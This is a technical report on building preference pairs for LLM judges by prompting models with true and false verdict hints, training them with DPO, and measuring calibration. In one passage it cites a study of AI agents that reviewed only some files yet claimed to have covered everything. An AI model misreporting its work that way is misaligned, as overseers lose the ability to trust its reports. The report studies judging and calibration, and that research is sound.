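# Training on Paired Reasoning Traces Made by Telling a Model Its Answer Is Right or Wrong

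## Preference pairs, reasoning traces and calibration

Training on paired reasoning traces is a method for improving how a language model judges answers, whether its own or another model's. Developers show a model a question and a proposed answer that they already know to be right or wrong. They tell the model that the answer is right and ask for reasoning that supports this verdict, then repeat the request, this time saying the answer is wrong. Further training makes the model favour the reasoning that supports the correct verdict.

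Suppose a question asks what twelve pens cost at three for £2, and the proposed answer is £6. A model told that this answer is wrong might write that twelve pens make four groups of three, that four times £2 is £8, and that £6 is too low. A model told that it is right has to justify £6, perhaps by miscounting the groups. The argument for £6 is a rationalisation, meaning reasoning composed to reach a conclusion already given. The argument for £8 is also a rationalisation, though less obviously, because the prompt gave the verdict before the model had done any arithmetic. How much this matters depends on what a model learns from training on such texts.

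### Reasoning traces and supervised fine-tuning

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text it writes before or around its answer or verdict. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) splits a response into a trace, an answer, and a number between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence in that answer. The model generates the number after the trace and the answer, so the reasoning in the trace can affect it. A generative judge works similarly, but it reads one or more existing answers and writes its reasons, followed by a verdict on those answers.

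Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given texts. For an input $x$ and a target text $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to each token given the input and the tokens before it. Each update makes the target text a little more probable. Nothing in the formula represents a bad answer, and the model learns the tone and length of the target along with its logic.

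Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, compared SFT with training that includes bad answers. They fine-tuned Falcon2-11B, an open model, on worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Accuracy on unseen GSM8K problems rose from 54.7% to 55.4%. On AQuA, a harder algebra test, it fell from 31.5% to 30.7%, a difference of two questions out of 254. They then made wrong copies of the same solution steps by replacing the digits at random, and trained the fine-tuned model to favour the originals. Accuracy rose to 58.9% on GSM8K and 35.0% on AQuA. No model argued for a false conclusion here, since the researchers made the wrong copies mechanically, but the format of the data matters for what follows. An original step and its altered copy form a preference pair, which is two texts for the same input, one marked chosen and one marked rejected.

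### Direct preference optimization

A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It raises the probability of chosen texts relative to rejected ones, measured against a frozen reference model, which is usually a copy of the model as it stood before this training began. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is for a single pair

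$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\bigr).$$

- $x$ is the input, for instance a question together with the answer to be judged.
- $y_w$ is the chosen text and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole text $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same quantity for the reference model.
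- $\Delta(y)$ is the log-ratio of a text $y$: the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the text more probable.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how tightly training ties the model to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues mostly used 0.1, and 0.5 for a summarisation task. A small $\beta$ leaves the model free to move further, which also bears on how confident it ends up.

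Over a whole dataset, training minimises the average of this loss.

Whole texts have very small probabilities, so the arithmetic is easier in logarithms. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the chosen trace and −115 to the rejected one. At the start the trained model is identical to the reference, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training raises the chosen trace to −112 and lowers the rejected one to −123, the bracket becomes $8 - (-8) = 16$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1.6, $\sigma(1.6)$ is 0.83, and the loss falls to 0.18. The loss would also be 0.18 if the chosen trace's log-probability had fallen by 4 and the rejected one's by 20, because the formula uses only the difference between the two changes.

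Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, 0.83 is the probability that the chosen text beats the rejected one, with $\beta$ times each text's log-ratio as its score. DPO weights each pair's update by one minus this probability, so the weight in the example starts at 0.5 and shrinks to 0.17 as the model gets the order right. This weighting turns out to be necessary. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen texts and lowered that of rejected ones without it, their model answered summarisation prompts with the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

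With reasoning traces, $y_w$ and $y_l$ contain both the reasons and the verdict, but the label often depends only on the verdict. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide whether an action in a phone app worked and helped with the user's task. They picked the chosen texts by final verdict only and computed the DPO probabilities over every token, noting that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation. If a chosen trace reaches the right verdict by a bad argument, DPO reinforces the bad argument too.

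### Calibration and its three measures

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that confidence can also show in the probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens, or in behaviour such as hedging and refusing. These signals can disagree, so a model whose token probabilities match its accuracy may still express no uncertainty in its answers.

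An invented example with ten predictions illustrates the three usual measures. A model states a confidence of 0.95 on each of five questions and gets four right. It states 0.85 on each of another five and gets one right. Its average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.50.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

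$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions and $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$. The 0.95 bin has accuracy 0.80, a gap of 0.15. The 0.85 bin has accuracy 0.20, a gap of 0.65. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.40; perfect calibration would give 0. With real data, the ECE depends on the choice of bin edges, which researchers rarely justify.

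The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one at 0.95 adds 0.9025. The ten predictions together give 0.38, and lower is better.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. A bettor draws one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bets that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bettor wins, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for perfect ranking. The example has five right and five wrong answers, so there are 25 possible pairs. The bettor wins 16, ties 8 and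 loses 1. Counting a tie as half a win gives 20 out of 25, or 0.80.

So this model ranks its answers well and is badly overconfident at the same time. Changing the stated numbers while leaving the ten answers alone shows how independent the two properties are:

| Stated confidence for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
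| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Changing the stated confidences to 0.80 and 0.20 removes the overconfidence but doesn't improve the ranking. Stating 0.50 every time also brings the ECE to zero, but then the confidence doesn't indicate which answers to trust. Reporting only the ECE or only the ranking can therefore mislead readers.

Real models behave much like the top row. Wang and colleagues sampled three open models on maths questions and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers also clustered at high values. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its trivia answers in the bins around 85% and 95%. They also found that, on multiple-choice tests, models that do not reason at length tended to state 95% when their own result appeared among the options,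 and 85% when it did not and they had to pick the nearest one. This inflated their ranking score, because the options gave them a clue about whether their result was right.

Rescaling has much the same effect on real data as in the table. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 made 554 decisions with an average confidence of 0.97, computed from token probabilities, but an accuracy of 53%. Softening all the probabilities with a single correction cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16 and barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.64 to 0.62.

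### The shortage of pairs

A preference pair for a judge needs two traces for the same input, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. Running the model several times on the ordinary prompt can produce both, but often all the samples reach the same verdict.

If each sample is right with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples are all right or all wrong with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$, a formula that *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) applies to groups of sampled answers in reinforcement learning. With eight samples per input, this probability is 6% at $p = 0.7$, 66% at $p = 0.95$, and 92% at $p = 0.99$. At $p = 0.99$, a developer would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong verdict.

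Judges are often this consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents that had reviewed only some of their files admitted this, left it out, or claimed to have covered everything. It judged each case eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 705 of 774 cases (91%). Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two older and smaller OpenAI models fifty times on each of 29 comparisons. About three in ten comparisons got the same verdict every time, and for the median comparison only 4% to 6% of verdicts differed from the majority. At that rate, eight samples would all agree roughly 60% to 70% of the time. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between runs, which ought to make verdicts less stable, so judges are probably even more consistent in everyday use.

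Repeated attempts at a problem often fail to produce both right and wrong answers. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reports that two small Qwen models attempted each of 1,000 maths problems fifty times; the smaller model never solved 34% of the problems, and the larger never solved 26%. When Wang and colleagues drew fifty responses per training question, 61% of the responses were to questions that the model had solved every time or never.

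Repeated sampling does not always produce a usable response for each side of a preference pair. Guo and colleagues drew five samples per input and dropped any input that lacked a usable response on either side. They got 559 pairs from 880 inputs, with at most two pairs per input, so at least 321 inputs contributed nothing. For a baseline judge, *J4R* (2025) instead removed the reasoning and trained on the verdict alone when all twenty sampled judgements agreed.

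Dropping inputs also limits the remaining pairs to questions that the model answers inconsistently. This removes the questions it gets wrong every time, and with them the confident errors that a better judge would most need to catch.

A verdict hint removes the shortage of pairs. The hint is an instruction, used only during data generation, that states whether an answer is right or wrong, or which of two answers is better. With one true hint and one false hint, any labelled input can in principle yield a pair, even if the model would always give the same verdict without a hint. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) adopted such hints for this reason in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, when they built a generative judge called Con-J.

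The drawback of inducing traces is that they differ from natural ones. The model writes a natural trace from the ordinary prompt, with no hint or answer shown. It writes an induced trace after seeing a verdict hint or the correct answer. A natural trace that reaches the wrong verdict records a mistake the model actually makes, whereas a false hint produces reasoning for a mistake the model might never have made unprompted. The developer also fixes the stance of every induced trace in advance, meaning the verdict it supports and how certain it sounds.

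Training on induced pairs may teach a model to recognise errors, or only to reproduce a prompted stance. The evidence comes from two different kinds of experiment. Some researchers use DPO on pairs written under opposite verdict hints, which is the method itself. Others use SFT on traces written with the correct answer in view and no rejected text, and much of the evidence of harm comes from these experiments. In both cases, the measures above can help distinguish the two outcomes. If a model has learned to recognise errors, it should give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones, and its AUROC should rise. If it has only learned to sound convinced, its confidence will rise on right and wrong answers alike, its AUROC will stay about the same, and its ECE will get worse if it was already overconfident.

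## How the paired traces are made

Well before anyone trained a judge on pairs, researchers showed models the answer and asked for the reasoning, to get training data for questions the models could not solve alone. Separately, work on chatbots introduced the use of opposed prompts to make both halves of a preference pair. Con-J combines these two methods. Later recipes differ in how much they reveal to the model and which traces they discard.

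### Two earlier methods

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with questions that had known answers but no worked reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, about ten solved examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for every question. They kept the traces that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. This works for a while, but the model eventually stops solving new questions because the kept traces come only from questions it can already solve.

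Whenever the model failed to reach the correct answer, the researchers added that answer to the prompt and asked again. One example in the hinted prompt is the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct among five options. It is followed by the reasoning that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a grocery cart fits best. For addition problems, they wrote the correct sum into the prompt and had the model fill in the column-by-column working.

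Let $x_i$ be a question and $y_i$ its correct answer. Let $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ be the reasoning and answer that the model writes without a hint, and $\hat r_i^{\text{hint}}$ and $\hat y_i^{\text{hint}}$ those it writes with one. Each round trains on

$$\{(x_i, \hat r_i, y_i) : \hat y_i = y_i\} \;\cup\; \{(x_i, \hat r_i^{\text{hint}}, y_i) : \hat y_i \neq y_i \text{ and } \hat y_i^{\text{hint}} = y_i\}.$$

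A hinted trace enters the training data only if the model failed without the hint and reached the right answer with it. Both sets store the question $x_i$ without the hint, so the model trains on hinted reasoning as though it had produced it without help. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of addition problems right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning.

STaR is a form of SFT that does not train on wrong traces. Zelikman and colleagues point out that its filter works like a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a failed attempt adds nothing to the update.

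The filter also checks only the final answer. A random guess passes 20% of the time when there are five options, and half the time when the model only has to judge an answer right or wrong. Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions yield many poor rationales, and much of judging is binary. A visible hint weakens the filter further, because the model can copy the answer even if its reasoning is bad.

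The other precursor, *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), kept the bad texts and used them. It aimed to make a chatbot more harmless or more helpful without human labels. The existing approach was to sample two replies to the same prompt and have a model pick the better one, but the replies were often too alike to rank. In one example from the paper, LLaMA-7B wrote two replies that both helped a user insult someone publicly, and the scoring model gave the second a 0.577 probability of being better. About 60% of the pairs in that dataset had an even smaller margin.

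RLCD uses two versions of each prompt, which differ in a bracketed description just before the assistant's reply. One describes the reply as harmless and the other as harmful. RLCD labels the reply to the "harmless" version as chosen and the reply to the "harmful" version as rejected, without scoring either. Yang and colleagues require the two prompts to produce replies that differ in the quality in question, but to be worded as similarly as possible otherwise, because any other difference can carry over into the replies and so into what the model learns.

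RLCD trained a separate preference model on these pairs, then used it to train the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The pairs contained dialogue replies and story outlines, but no reasoning traces. When LLaMA-7B made the data, human raters found RLCD's chatbot more harmless than one trained on scored pairs (5.62 to 3.38, where the two scores add up to 9). When a 30-billion-parameter model made the data, the gap shrank to 4.71 against 4.29. The larger model was probably better at ranking similar replies, which left less to gain from labelling by prompt.

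A verdict hint resembles RLCD's bracketed description, but RLCD assumes the model followed the description when it labels the replies, while verdict pairs are labeled using data with known verdicts. The instructions also differ in purpose. RLCD uses the word "harmful" to get a worse reply, whereas a false verdict hint is meant to get the best available argument for something untrue.

### Con-J's algorithm

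Ye and colleagues described Con-J in 2024. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the conference version. The input is a question with two answers and a human label for which answer is better. One example asks for the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres. Answer 1 gives 6 and answer 2 gives 5. The ordinary prompt asks the model to choose the better answer and reply in JSON, a text format with named fields, with the rationale in the first field and the number of the better answer in the second.

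For each comparison in the dataset, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the ordinary prompt eight times with random sampling and a limit of 512 tokens per output.
2. Check each verdict against the human label. A judgment that picks the better answer is positive. A judgment that picks the worse answer is negative, and so is one with no readable verdict.
3. Pair positive judgments with negative ones. These are natural pairs.
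4. Write two hinted prompts, one with the true verdict and one with the false verdict.
5. Generate a judgment from each. The judgment from the true hint becomes the chosen text and the judgment from the false hint becomes the rejected text.
6. Add all the pairs to the training set, each with the ordinary prompt as its input.

Ye and colleagues describe step 3 in two inconsistent ways. Their printed algorithm pairs every positive judgment with every negative one, which would give 16 pairs from a four-to-four split and 7 from a seven-to-one split. In the text, they give a maximum of four pairs, which is the limit if each judgment appears in only one pair.

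Steps 4 and 5 run on every comparison, even when the eight samples disagree. According to the text, a comparison that splits the model evenly supplies four natural pairs and one induced pair, while one that the model gets right or wrong all eight times supplies only the induced pair. The hint therefore adds pairs from comparisons the model consistently gets wrong, and requires two extra generations per comparison. The maths dataset had about 50,000 comparisons and the final maths judge trained on about 64,000 pairs, so most of those pairs were probably induced. The induced pairs seem to have mattered, since the judge was less accurate without them.

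The hinted prompt repeats the task, the question and both answers, then adds, "Given that answer α is better than answer β, please provide the rationale." For the prism, the true hint puts 1 for α and 2 for β, and the false hint swaps them. Nothing else changes, so the two prompts meet RLCD's requirement of similar wording almost exactly. The prompt also includes a sample of the JSON output with the winning number already filled in. The model still writes its rationale before its verdict, as it does without a hint, but it has already read the verdict in the prompt.

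Ye and colleagues check the eight ordinary samples against the human label, but they add the hinted judgments to the training set without this check. They test only whether each hinted output is valid JSON. If it is not, they use a second prompt to get the rationale alone and insert it into a template that already contains the verdict.

A label check would remove very few traces, because the model only has to copy a number from its prompt. Errors are more likely in the rationale, which might quote the hint as its reason or argue for the answer it is supposed to reject, and still end up in the dataset.

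Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the chosen text in 12,000 maths pairs, both natural and induced. GPT-4o agreed with the chosen verdict in 9,050 of them. The disagreements may reflect GPT-4o's mistakes more than wrong verdicts, since its accuracy on the same kind of comparison was only 75%. Among the 9,050, it gave 35% of the rationales less than full marks, either for correctness or for how well they supported the verdict, so these texts had the right verdict but a flawed or unclear rationale.

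A natural judgment that reaches the limit of 512 tokens breaks off before the verdict and counts as negative, so the rejected text in some natural pairs may have nothing wrong with it except its length. Ye and colleagues kept this rule because the trained judge's outputs otherwise became longer and longer.

The training loss uses the ordinary prompt for both natural and induced pairs, so the hint, which is the sentence beginning "Given that", never appears in training. This leaves a train-inference mismatch, because the induced traces were written with a hint that the trained model won't have. For example, the chosen rationale for the prism might begin with the claim that answer 2 contains a calculation error. The model that wrote it had the hint that answer 2 was worse, but the trained judge has to work that out without one.

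### What other recipes reveal and discard

*RAG-Match* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made DPO pairs much as Con-J does in its hinted step. Its model rates how well a document answers a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (excellent). For each of 3,000 examples with human ratings, Jiang and colleagues picked a wrong rating next to the human one, such as 1 or 3 for a document rated 2. The model then wrote one trace to fit each rating. The trace for the human rating became the chosen text, and the trace for the wrong rating became the rejected text. The paper does not give the prompt for this step or describe a filter.

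Choosing a neighbouring rating keeps the pairs difficult, since a trace rating an excellent document as irrelevant would be easy to reject. But it does not make the wrong traces typical of the model's real errors. Before this training, the model rated documents too high in 50% of test cases and too low in 7%, so about seven in eight errors were overratings. If the sampling picked the rating above and the rating below equally often wherever both existed, the label counts imply that only about 51% of rejected traces supported too high a rating, and the rest supported too low a rating.

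The other recipes here produce no pairs. They turn induced traces into SFT data, so there is no reason to give a false hint.

In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could criticise and correct its own solutions. They collected solutions to maths problems from large reasoning models and compared each final answer with the reference answer. A large model then wrote a critique of each solution under one of two prompts. They told it that its last solution was incorrect if the answer was wrong, or that the solution was correct if the answer was right. Both prompts forbid any mention of having been told this, and neither includes the reference answer, so the model still has to find any mistake itself.

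For wrong answers, Xu and colleagues had a model try the problem again with the critique in view and kept the example only if the new answer was right. This filter is stricter than checking the critique's verdict, because a critique that points to the wrong step is less likely to help. Bad critiques can still pass, though, because a strong model may solve the problem on a second attempt whatever the critique contains. Critiques of right answers did not have to pass a similar test. The finished dataset had only 1,730 examples, about half of them ordinary solutions without a critique.

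*Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller critic, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave it more help. Its method, Mirror-Critique, shows the critic a complete reference solution next to the solution it must assess. The critic isn't told whether that solution is right. It compares the two, writes a numbered analysis, and ends with "True" or "False". The prompt forbids phrases such as "correct answer", though the paper's sample critique contains "The correct answer is 56".

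Yang and colleagues discarded every critique with the wrong verdict. They would expect more wrong verdicts than in Con-J, because the critic had to work out the verdict itself. Some bad explanations still passed the filter. In samples of 30 critiques that had passed, human checkers accepted the content of only 77% to 80%. The researchers used the remaining critiques for SFT and then continued training with reinforcement learning.

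*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) used hints during reinforcement learning itself. Its models match descriptions of software flaws and cyberattacks to standard identifiers, such as one of 944 codes for types of weakness. The model attempts each prompt eight times. If no attempt is fully correct, the paper's method, MinervaRL, gives the correct label to a slowly updated copy of the model, which writes four candidate short rationales.

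A program checks the label in each candidate, and further filters remove rationales that leak the hint or explain the label poorly. The model then trains on the remaining candidates with SFT, using the original prompt as input, alongside its reinforcement learning. As in STaR, a prompt receives hints only if the model has failed it, and stops receiving them once the model gets it right.

| Method | What the model learns from the prompt | What the researchers discard | Resulting data |
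|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | The correct answer, after a failed attempt | Traces with a wrong final answer | SFT |
| RLCD | Whether the reply should be good or bad | Nothing | Pairs for a preference model |
| Con-J (hinted step) | Which answer is better, once truly and once falsely | Nothing | Pairs for DPO |
| RAG-Match | The human rating, or a wrong one next to it | No filter described | Pairs for DPO |
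| Double-Checker | Whether the solution is right | Critiques of wrong solutions, if the next attempt also fails | SFT |
| Mirror-Critique | A full reference solution | Critiques with a wrong verdict | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
| MinervaRL | The correct label, after eight attempts without full success | Rationales with a wrong label, a leaked hint or a poor explanation | SFT alongside reinforcement learning |

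A weak critic that sees a reference solution can find errors it would otherwise miss, but its critique may depend on a comparison that the trained model cannot make. A critic told only whether the answer is right or wrong has to reason from the question and the solution it is critiquing, which is closer to the trained model's position, but it may invent a fault if it cannot find the real one.

### One problem with four traces

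Con-J compares two answers at once. When a judge instead assesses one answer at a time, the answer and the hint can each be right or wrong. Suppose the question asks for the original price of a coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount. The right answer is £100. A tempting wrong answer is £96, which comes from adding 20% of £80 to £80. The four traces below are invented.

| Proposed answer | Model told "right" | Model told "wrong" |
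|---|---|---|
| £100 (in fact right) | *Chosen:* "After a 20% discount, the coat costs 80% of its original price. 80% of £100 is £80, which matches. The answer is right." | *Rejected:* "The discount was 20%, and 20% of £80 is £16. Adding that back gives £96, so £100 is too high. The answer is wrong." |
| £96 (in fact wrong) | *Rejected:* "20% of £80 is £16. Adding the discount back to the sale price gives £96. The answer is right." | *Chosen:* "A 20% discount on £96 is £19.20, which leaves £76.80 and not £80. The answer is wrong." |

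The two texts in each row form a pair because they share an input, which is the question with a proposed answer of £100 in the top row and £96 in the bottom row. In each pair, the chosen trace is the one the model wrote when given the true hint.

Each verdict appears once on the chosen side and once on the rejected side, so a model can't do well on both pairs just by calling more answers right or more answers wrong. This balance depends on having both rows. If a developer collected mostly wrong answers, most chosen traces would end with "the answer is wrong", and a judge could do well on most pairs by always giving that verdict. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem in reinforcement learning without pairs. About 75% of the solutions in one training run were wrong, and their verifier soon tended to call everything false. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.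 A judge that compares two answers could learn to favor the first one if the better answer usually comes first. Ye and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers.

These four traces are about as good as one could hope for. Both rejected traces contain the same natural mistake, and in both chosen traces the model checks the proposed price by taking 20% off it. Real outputs can be much worse. A model told that £100 is right might write that shops like round prices and £100 is one. The verdict is true, so the trace would pass a verdict filter and become a chosen text. Of the SFT recipes above, only MinervaRL has a separate filter for rationale quality.

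False hints cause a different problem when the model can easily get the right answer. If it is told that £100 is wrong, it might correctly calculate that 80% of £100 is £80 and still label the answer wrong. A verdict filter would keep this trace because its verdict matches the hint. Both traces in the pair would then contain the same correct arithmetic and differ mainly in the verdict.

The model might also conclude that £100 is right despite the hint. If a developer drops that output, the question has no rejected text, and pairs are again scarce for the inputs on which the model is most consistent.

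## What the training loss can learn from the pairs

For each pair, the DPO loss depends on only four log-probabilities, which makes it simple enough to work out what perfect training would produce.

### An ideal learner

The following derivation is original to this report. It starts from the standard DPO loss and assumes that the two traces for an input differ only in stance.

Let $R$ be the trace for the proposed answer and $W$ the trace against it. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right, given the information the model can extract from the question and the answer. A model that handles percentages well can detect that £96 is a bad answer to the coat problem, so its $p$ is close to 0. A weaker model might only detect that £96 looks plausible. If 70% of the plausible-looking answers in the training data are right, its $p$ is 0.7.

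Among inputs with the same $p$, the chosen trace is $R$ in a share $p$ of the pairs and $W$ in the rest. Let $d = \Delta(R) - \Delta(W)$, the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of $R$ against $W$. The average loss on these inputs is

$$L(d) = -p \log \sigma(\beta d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\beta d),$$

and its slope is $-\beta\,[p - \sigma(\beta d)]$. While $\sigma(\beta d)$ is below $p$, raising $d$ lowers the loss. Once it is above $p$, lowering $d$ does. The minimum is therefore at $\sigma(\beta d) = p$, or $\beta d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Writing $d$ out in full gives

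$$\frac{\pi_\theta(R \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(W \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(W \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The odds of arguing "right" are the reference model's odds, multiplied by the true odds raised to the power $1/\beta$.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the same formula for ordinary preference data, where $p$ is the share of human raters who prefer one text to the other. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, prove a version for any number of texts and check their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. In this version, each text's probability is its reference probability times a fitted strength raised to the power $1/\beta$, rescaled so that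 the probabilities add up to 1.

The table gives the share of samples in which the ideal learner argues that the answer is right, assuming the reference model's odds are even.

| Probability that the answer is right | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 59.9% | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
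| 0.90 | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9999% |

With $\beta = 1$, the model generates an argument for "right" exactly as often as such answers are right. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.7$, it generates an argument for "wrong" about once in 4,800 samples, although 30% of these answers are wrong. Small values of $\beta$ are common. Rafailov and colleagues mostly used 0.1, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) calls 0.01 a standard choice. A large $\beta$ causes the opposite error. At $\beta = 5$, the highest value that Rafailov and colleagues tried, the model would generate an argument for "right" only 54% of the time instead of 70%.

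The percentages are in the same order in every column of the table, so their AUROC would be the same for all three values of $\beta$, but their ECE would get worse as $\beta$ shrinks. Training can therefore teach a model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones while also making it overconfident.

In principle, a developer who has both models can still recover the calibrated probability. Since $\sigma(\beta d) = p$ at the optimum, the developer can compute $d$ from the two traces and then calculate $\sigma(\beta d)$, which gives 0.7. Someone who reads a single trace from the trained model can't do this.

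### Why a larger β does not guarantee calibration

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives calibrated verdicts only if the reference model gives each verdict equally often. Suppose instead that it gives the verdict "right" in 70% of samples for answers that are right 70% of the time. The formula multiplies the model's odds of 7 to 3 by the labels' odds, also 7 to 3. This counts the same information twice, so the trained model gives the verdict "right" 84.5% of the time.

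Holliday and colleagues describe DPO as a generalised form of Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior belief and the preferences are new evidence. So a developer who runs several rounds of DPO, each time using the model from the previous round as the new reference, treats similar pairs as fresh evidence in each round. If the ideal learner starts undecided, with $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.7$, it would argue "right" in 70% of samples after one round, 84.5% after two and 92.7% after three.

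A larger $\beta$ also makes it harder to correct a biased reference model. If the reference model argues "right" 95% of the time on answers that are right only 40% of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ lowers this to 93%. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers it to 25%, which correctly favors "wrong" but is again too confident.

Memorisation is a bigger problem, because it removes $\beta$'s influence. The derivation averages over inputs that look alike to the model, but a large model can usually tell all the training questions apart, and each proposed answer has only one correct verdict. If the model memorises these verdicts, $p$ is 0 or 1 for every training input. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one text always wins against another, the DPO optimum gives the losing text a probability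 of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. They add that such one-sided results easily happen by accident in a small dataset, because a text that would win 80% of comparisons may win all of the few it appears in.

Training never reaches this limit, and developers can stop early to stay further from it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also propose a loss called IPO (identity preference optimisation), which is the squared distance between $d$ and a fixed target. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) sets the target at $1/(2\beta)$. With that target, the optimum for verdict pairs is $d = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model is equally likely to argue either verdict, the trained model would argue "right" 99.3% of the time at $p = 1$ and 88% of the time at $p = 0.7$. IPO therefore keeps the model from complete certainty but does not calibrate it.

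Label smoothing, which trains as if a small share of the labels were wrong, has a similar weakness. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) recommends it with DPO for better-calibrated responses. If training assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, raising $\sigma(\beta d)$ above 0.9 increases the loss. At $\beta = 0.1$, a value of 0.9 corresponds to odds of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one. Smoothing therefore keeps the optimum finite, but the odds are still too high for a user to notice any doubt.

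### How far real training falls short

Real models do not come close to the ideal learner. Chen and colleagues measured how often chat models assigned the preferred text a higher probability than the rejected one. Two open models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, each did so for 42% of pairs from one dataset of ordinary chat replies, while perfect training would have reached about 99%. Long texts have low probabilities, which partly explains the low score, but correcting for length raised the scores only to 54% and 53%.

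The arithmetic of the loss suggests why. In the earlier example, the rejected trace started with a log-probability 5 higher than the chosen one. To reverse this order, training has to raise $d$ above 5, where the loss is 0.47 with $\beta = 0.1$. If the gap were 50, the order would not reverse until the loss had fallen to 0.007. By then the pair's weight in the update would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so training on that pair would have nearly stopped. Chen and colleagues prove that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can be almost impossible for DPO to correct, and they found that it rarely reversed a ranking in practice.

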